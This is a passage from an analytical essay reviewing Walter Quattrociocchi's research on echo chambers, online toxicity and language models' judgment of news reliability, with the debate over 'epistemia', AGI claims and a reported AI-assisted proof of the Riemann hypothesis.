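These experiments don't completely rule out the algorithm as a cause. They lasted only three months, and participants' friends and the news media carried on as before. The group came closest to replying in its 2024 paper on toxic comments, where it warned that even data from special agreements with companies like Meta may not be enough to separate human behaviour from the effects of a platform's design. That warning is fair for records of ordinary use, but less convincing for experiments that assign feeds at random, because random assignment isolates the effect of changing the feed.

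How common echo chambers are depends heavily on the definition. *Echo chamber detection and analysis* quotes Axel Bruns, a leading sceptic, who reserves the term for groups whose members connect with each other "to the exclusion of outsiders". Anna passes Cinelli's test for homophily but fails Bruns's test for exclusion because one of the four people she follows leans the other way.

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* found that studies of who connects with whom tend to find echo chambers, while surveys and studies of people's whole media diet tend not to. Stricter tests of connections can also find fewer echo chambers. *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers* discarded links that chance could explain and found few echo chambers in the debate over Covid vaccines. Those were small but accounted for a significant part of the retweeting.

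Quattrociocchi's group has good evidence that people who engage with contested subjects cluster with their own side on Facebook and Twitter. It hasn't shown that most users belong to such clusters, or that the platforms created them.

### Three decades of arguments

The group's next large study emphasized the role of people more than that of platforms. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) gathered about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years, starting with the discussion system Usenet in 1989. They used Google's Perspective, an automatic classifier, to score each comment for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to make someone leave a discussion. They counted comments that scored above 0.6 as toxic.

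Toxic comments were a minority everywhere, from 1% in Reddit's science forum to 19% in two forums on Voat, an unmoderated platform that has since closed. Longer conversations were more toxic in almost every data set. But toxicity didn't increase as a conversation went on, and people dropped out of toxic and civil threads at much the same rate. Avalle and colleagues concluded that toxic language doesn't necessarily drive people away, although the classifier defines it as language likely to do so. They couldn't count people who read a hostile thread and decided never to join.

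Disagreement seems to explain more. The researchers could estimate participants' political leanings in four data sets from Facebook, Twitter and Gab, and they used the spread of leanings in a thread to measure controversy. Longer threads were more politically mixed and more toxic. This complicates the group's earlier picture of Facebook, because the longest arguments under its news posts were between left-leaning and right-leaning users.

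The authors took the persistence of these patterns as a sign of "the pivotal role of human behaviour". But in the 34 years of data, all the comments from before 2006, about 1% of the total, come from Usenet, and all the later ones come from other platforms. Any comparison of the 1990s with today is therefore also a comparison of platforms.

Behaviour can also change within one platform. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, followed Reddit and Wikipedia users across 14 years. Before 2013, people tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed on either site, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. This suggests that something besides human nature affected their behaviour, though it doesn't contradict the finding about long threads.

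Di Marco, Loru and colleagues also used the group's long record to study vocabulary in *Patterns of linguistic simplification on social media platforms over time* (PNAS, 2024). They found that comments had become shorter and their vocabulary less varied on nearly every platform.

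## Why does he say that language models only simulate judgment, and is he right?

Quattrociocchi's group used Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) to tell reliable news outlets from questionable ones in its Covid study. By 2025 people were giving language models the same kind of task. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked whether models rated outlets as human experts do, and whether they reached those ratings in the same way. They found considerable agreement on the ratings but concluded that the models were probably relying on associations between words.

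They have good evidence for the agreement but only indirect evidence about what happens inside the models, and several of Quattrociocchi's later statements go further than that evidence supports.

### Six models rate the news

The researchers used 1,188 English-language outlets that NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, had rated reliable and 1,098 that it had rated unreliable. They gave the text of each homepage to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models have since replaced all six. The prompt didn't define reliability or give examples. Each model had to call the outlet reliable or unreliable, place it on a left-to-right political scale, and list keywords that explained its choice.

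All six models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. Some also labelled many reliable outlets unreliable, including Llama 4 Maverick (35% of them) and GPT-4o mini (32%). MBFC had also rated 916 of the outlets, and the models often matched more than 90% of its high- and low-credibility ratings. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini labelled about three-quarters of MBFC's medium-credibility outlets unreliable, though a yes-or-no question has no correct answer for those.

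Models were also more likely to reject a reliable outlet if it leaned right. Loru and colleagues think this probably reflects the training text, where extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together, and they don't take it as a sign of partisan views.

The most telling result came from a test in which the models saw only an outlet's web address. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision $P$ (how many of the outlets that a model puts in a category belong there) and recall $R$ (how many of those that belong there it finds):

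$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9 scores about 0.85, and a perfect model scores 1. Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77 respectively, so it gained almost nothing from reading the page.

The models evidently relied on what they had already learned about each outlet, as people do. Someone who knows the BBC doesn't need to study its homepage before calling it reliable. MBFC also publishes its ratings online, so the models may have been trained on some of them, which would explain part of their agreement with the experts.

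### Fifty people do the same task

The researchers then recruited 50 Italian speakers with no training in assessing sources. Each person chose five of six criteria, ranked them, and browsed six Italian news sites, reading up to two articles on each. They scored every site from 1 to 5 on the chosen criteria and rated it reliable or unreliable. Each session took 15 to 20 minutes.

The AI side of this comparison was a set of agents, not the six models. Each agent was a program that used a language model for one step of the task, and all of them ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent ranked the criteria, two fetched the homepage and up to two articles, five scored one criterion each, and the last gave a verdict. Some sites blocked the agents, so the comparison covers 27 of the 37 sites that people rated. Fifty people rated six sites each, so a site had about eight human ratings on average.

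The agents and the people both put factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently ranked transparency about ownership in their top three, while people rarely chose it and often put it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

The agents flagged every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but also 77% of those that people considered reliable. A rater who rejects nearly every site will catch all the unreliable ones, so the perfect score isn't very impressive. The people did worse, since their answers had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's ratings.

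This result is awkward for the idea of epistemia, that plausibility replaces verification when models judge. People cared more about tone and style, while the agents considered who owned the site, as professional fact-checkers do. The paper acknowledges both findings, but still says that people's concern for accuracy "likely reflects deliberative reasoning" and that the models' emphasis on it seems to come from word patterns.

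The experiment recorded the models' rankings, scores and verdicts but did not examine their internal workings, so it measured neither process. The keywords are also output, and a model could list "transparency" whether or not transparency had affected its verdict. In the abstract, the authors write that models "may rely on lexical associations", but in the conclusion they make the claim without "may".

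### Seven differences

Quattrociocchi made the general argument two months later in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written with Valerio Capraro, a psychologist at the University of Milano-Bicocca, and the physicist Matjaž Perc. They divide human judgment into seven stages and contrast each with what they take to be its counterpart in a language model.

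| Difference | People | Language models, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from what they see, hear and sense around them | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a situation, with its objects and intentions | Cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words |
| Experience | Draw on memories and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Draw on statistical associations |
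| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what might have happened | Follow correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice their own doubt and can withhold judgment | Can't monitor their uncertainty and must answer |
| Value | Have something at stake in being right | Predict the next token with nothing at stake |

Their example of grounding is the threat "say that again and see what happens". Someone in the room hears the tense voice and sees the speaker's face, while a model with only a transcript may treat the words as neutral. But a person reading the transcript would lack those cues too, so the contrast comes partly from the person in the room having more information than the model. The authors accept that newer models are better at recognising sarcasm and emotion in text, but consider the improvement fragile.

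On metacognition, they argue that a person who doesn't know something can notice this and decline to answer, whereas a model that writes "I'm not sure" is only producing another likely phrase. This claim is hard to test as stated, because any sign of doubt from a model can be dismissed in the same way. More usefully, they propose testing whether a system asks for missing information and whether it refuses to answer when there is too little evidence. A model that did both reliably would at least have a working substitute for the ability they say it lacks.

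Behind the seven differences is an account of how models write. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next one:

$$P(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

After "The capital of Australia is", a language model might assign "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.15, then pick the next word at random according to those probabilities. No step in this process marks either city as the true answer. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors describe the process as a random walk from token to token, and infer that models have no beliefs or picture of the world.

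Describing how a word is picked doesn't justify this inference, because any reasoning would have to happen earlier, in the computation that produces the 0.8. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) make the related point in *Beyond Epistemia* that the probabilities depend on many layers of processing of the entire context, which the image of a walk between words leaves out.

### What does "epistemia" refer to?

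The word's meaning has shifted. In the 2025 experiment, it referred to a gap between how models and people judge. In the December paper, Quattrociocchi and colleagues call it a structural condition in which people get an answer without the work of judging it, and say it is "not a psychological quirk". But in his 2026 Scientific American essay, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, he calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models".

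The December paper also says that epistemia persists when a system's answers are accurate. That makes sense for a claim about users, since someone can accept a correct answer without checking it. It also means that more accurate models can't refute the idea. Testing it would require giving people AI answers and seeing whether they check less than they would with, say, a list of search results. The 2025 experiment didn't do this, because its participants never saw an AI's answer.

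### The public case in 2026

In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published a short reply in the journal and a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, in Marcus's newsletter. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean flexible and reliable competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

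They argue that high scores on tests don't establish this. Developers can train systems for the tests, and similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even new ones, without being capable of flexible reasoning. The three also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast depends on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do.

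They adopt a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for whom intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments. This causes them some difficulty, because the definition sets no condition on how a system achieves its goals. A machine that achieved them by "statistical approximation" would still count as intelligent.

They also describe the 2025 experiment in ways that the original paper's main text doesn't support. According to the reply, people often withheld firm judgment and cited their uncertainty, while models stayed confident even when the input flagged the evidence as uncertain. In the published procedure, people had to answer yes or no, and the main text reports neither behaviour.

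The Scientific American essay has a similar problem. Quattrociocchi writes that 50 people and six models rated news sources and justified their ratings, and that the people referred to facts, past events and experience. The paper's main text describes no written justifications from the participants, and it compares the participants with the Gemini agents. Such justifications would be the most direct evidence that people and models reason differently.

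In the essay, Quattrociocchi compares a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. He still recommends the models for drafting, summarizing and exploring ideas, under human oversight, and doesn't want readers to fear or reject them.

He made the same argument in the open letter that he and Enrico Nardelli presented to the Chamber of Deputies in May. According to Mondo Digitale, they reject stories of AI as saviour or catastrophe and call for a public debate based on what the systems can do. The letter says that when these systems seem to reason, they are combining patterns learned from data, with no direct access to the world and no independent means of verification. It asks computer scientists to help explain this to the public. Nardelli wrote on 7 May that several dozen colleagues had said they agreed.

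The argument about understanding is little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe, because a system that controls something important can do damage whether or not it understands what it is doing.

### What he asks of regulators and schools

The December paper has the most detailed proposals. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want regulators to consider where AI may replace human judgment, as well as harmful output. In fields such as medicine and law, they want a named person to review and answer for decisions that involve AI. They find a "made with AI" label too vague, and would require a statement of what the system did not do, such as check its sources.

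They propose teaching "epistemic literacy" in schools and professional training. Students would learn to distinguish a system that retrieves evidence from one that composes text, to check answers more carefully when more depends on them, and to recognise when to ask an expert. Institutions would have to make clear who is responsible for work done with AI.

Most of this is sensible even if the theory is wrong. A hospital needs to know who checked a diagnosis, whether or not the software understands medicine.

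### Tools, texts and an unequal comparison

The letter drew objections within hours. De Martin (2026), in *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, shared it on the mailing list of Nexa, a research center in Turin, where another member, Guido Vetere, explained why he wouldn't sign. Vetere argued that products such as Claude and ChatGPT no longer just predict the next token. They also run in loops, use tools and evaluate their context, so he thought the claims about access to the world and verification should be reexamined. He also asked how people know that the earth isn't flat. Few have seen it or done the experiments, he argued, and most have learned it from others, largely through texts.

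Quattrociocchi and his co-authors had anticipated the first objection in their December paper, where they call tools and document retrieval "partial mitigations" that can make answers more persuasive without giving the model beliefs or responsibility. That may be true of the model, but the letter's claim is about verification. A system that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the fault has checked its work against something outside itself. Even the Gemini agents in the 2025 experiment could fetch the pages they were rating.

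Vetere's second objection weakens the contrast on grounding, since much human knowledge is also second-hand. But the contrast remains, because people learn to read after years of dealing with objects and other people.

In *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (Attardi and Nardelli, 2026), Giuseppe Attardi, also a computer scientist, objected that nobody has defined understanding "in the human sense", so denying it to machines means little. He argued that what counts is whether they can do the work. He pointed to solutions of open mathematical problems as evidence that models do more than rearrange their data, and in a later message added that a single counterexample was enough.

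Nardelli replied that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. He accepted that a textual description can be enough in mathematics, but said that in the rest of science, descriptions have to be tested against reality. He also dismissed Attardi's evidence, which included a YouTube video and a paper by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, as too weak.

Attardi complained that Quattrociocchi publicly belittled people who disagreed with him. Attardi himself compared people who struggle to accept deep learning to opponents of Copernicus and Darwin.

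Cabitza and Colombo offer the most careful criticism. They accept that fluent text can pass for knowledge and that models have no experience or responsibility. But they object that the December paper compares a model without the tools, users and organizations around it to a person with a body, colleagues, instruments and institutions that catch mistakes. People on their own also confuse correlation with cause and are often overconfident. Much of what makes human knowledge reliable comes from written records, replication and review.

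They illustrate this with two doctors who use the same model. One asks it a question directly. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, shows them separately from the model's summary, displays conflicts between sources, and requires the doctor to sign off each claim before it enters the patient's record. The model is no closer to understanding medicine in the second case, but the answer is much more trustworthy, and a theory based only on the model's inner workings can't explain the difference.

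The 2025 experiment supports them. Its 50 participants had bodies, memories and goals, but still couldn't match the ratings that NewsGuard's staff produce using written standards and a fixed procedure.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote in their reply to Chen that language models "struggle with long-horizon reasoning" and depend heavily on people to set up, evaluate and correct their work. Following the mathematician Terence Tao, they attributed AI proofs of some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős mainly to rapid search and recombination of existing techniques, and noted that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure.

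On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

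The proof contradicts the claim about long-horizon reasoning, at least in mathematics. Obscurity can't explain the result either, since the problem was the most famous in the field. The point about recombination is also much weaker. If the proof used only existing techniques, mathematicians had those techniques and hadn't managed to combine them. The claim about human help holds up better. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

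A proof doesn't refute the other parts of Quattrociocchi's argument. It doesn't show that Claude has experiences or goals of its own, or that it is equally reliable in legal work. It also isn't evidence about whether people accept AI answers without checking them. People did check this proof, using software that can test every line, but no such software exists for a medical opinion or the reliability of a newspaper.
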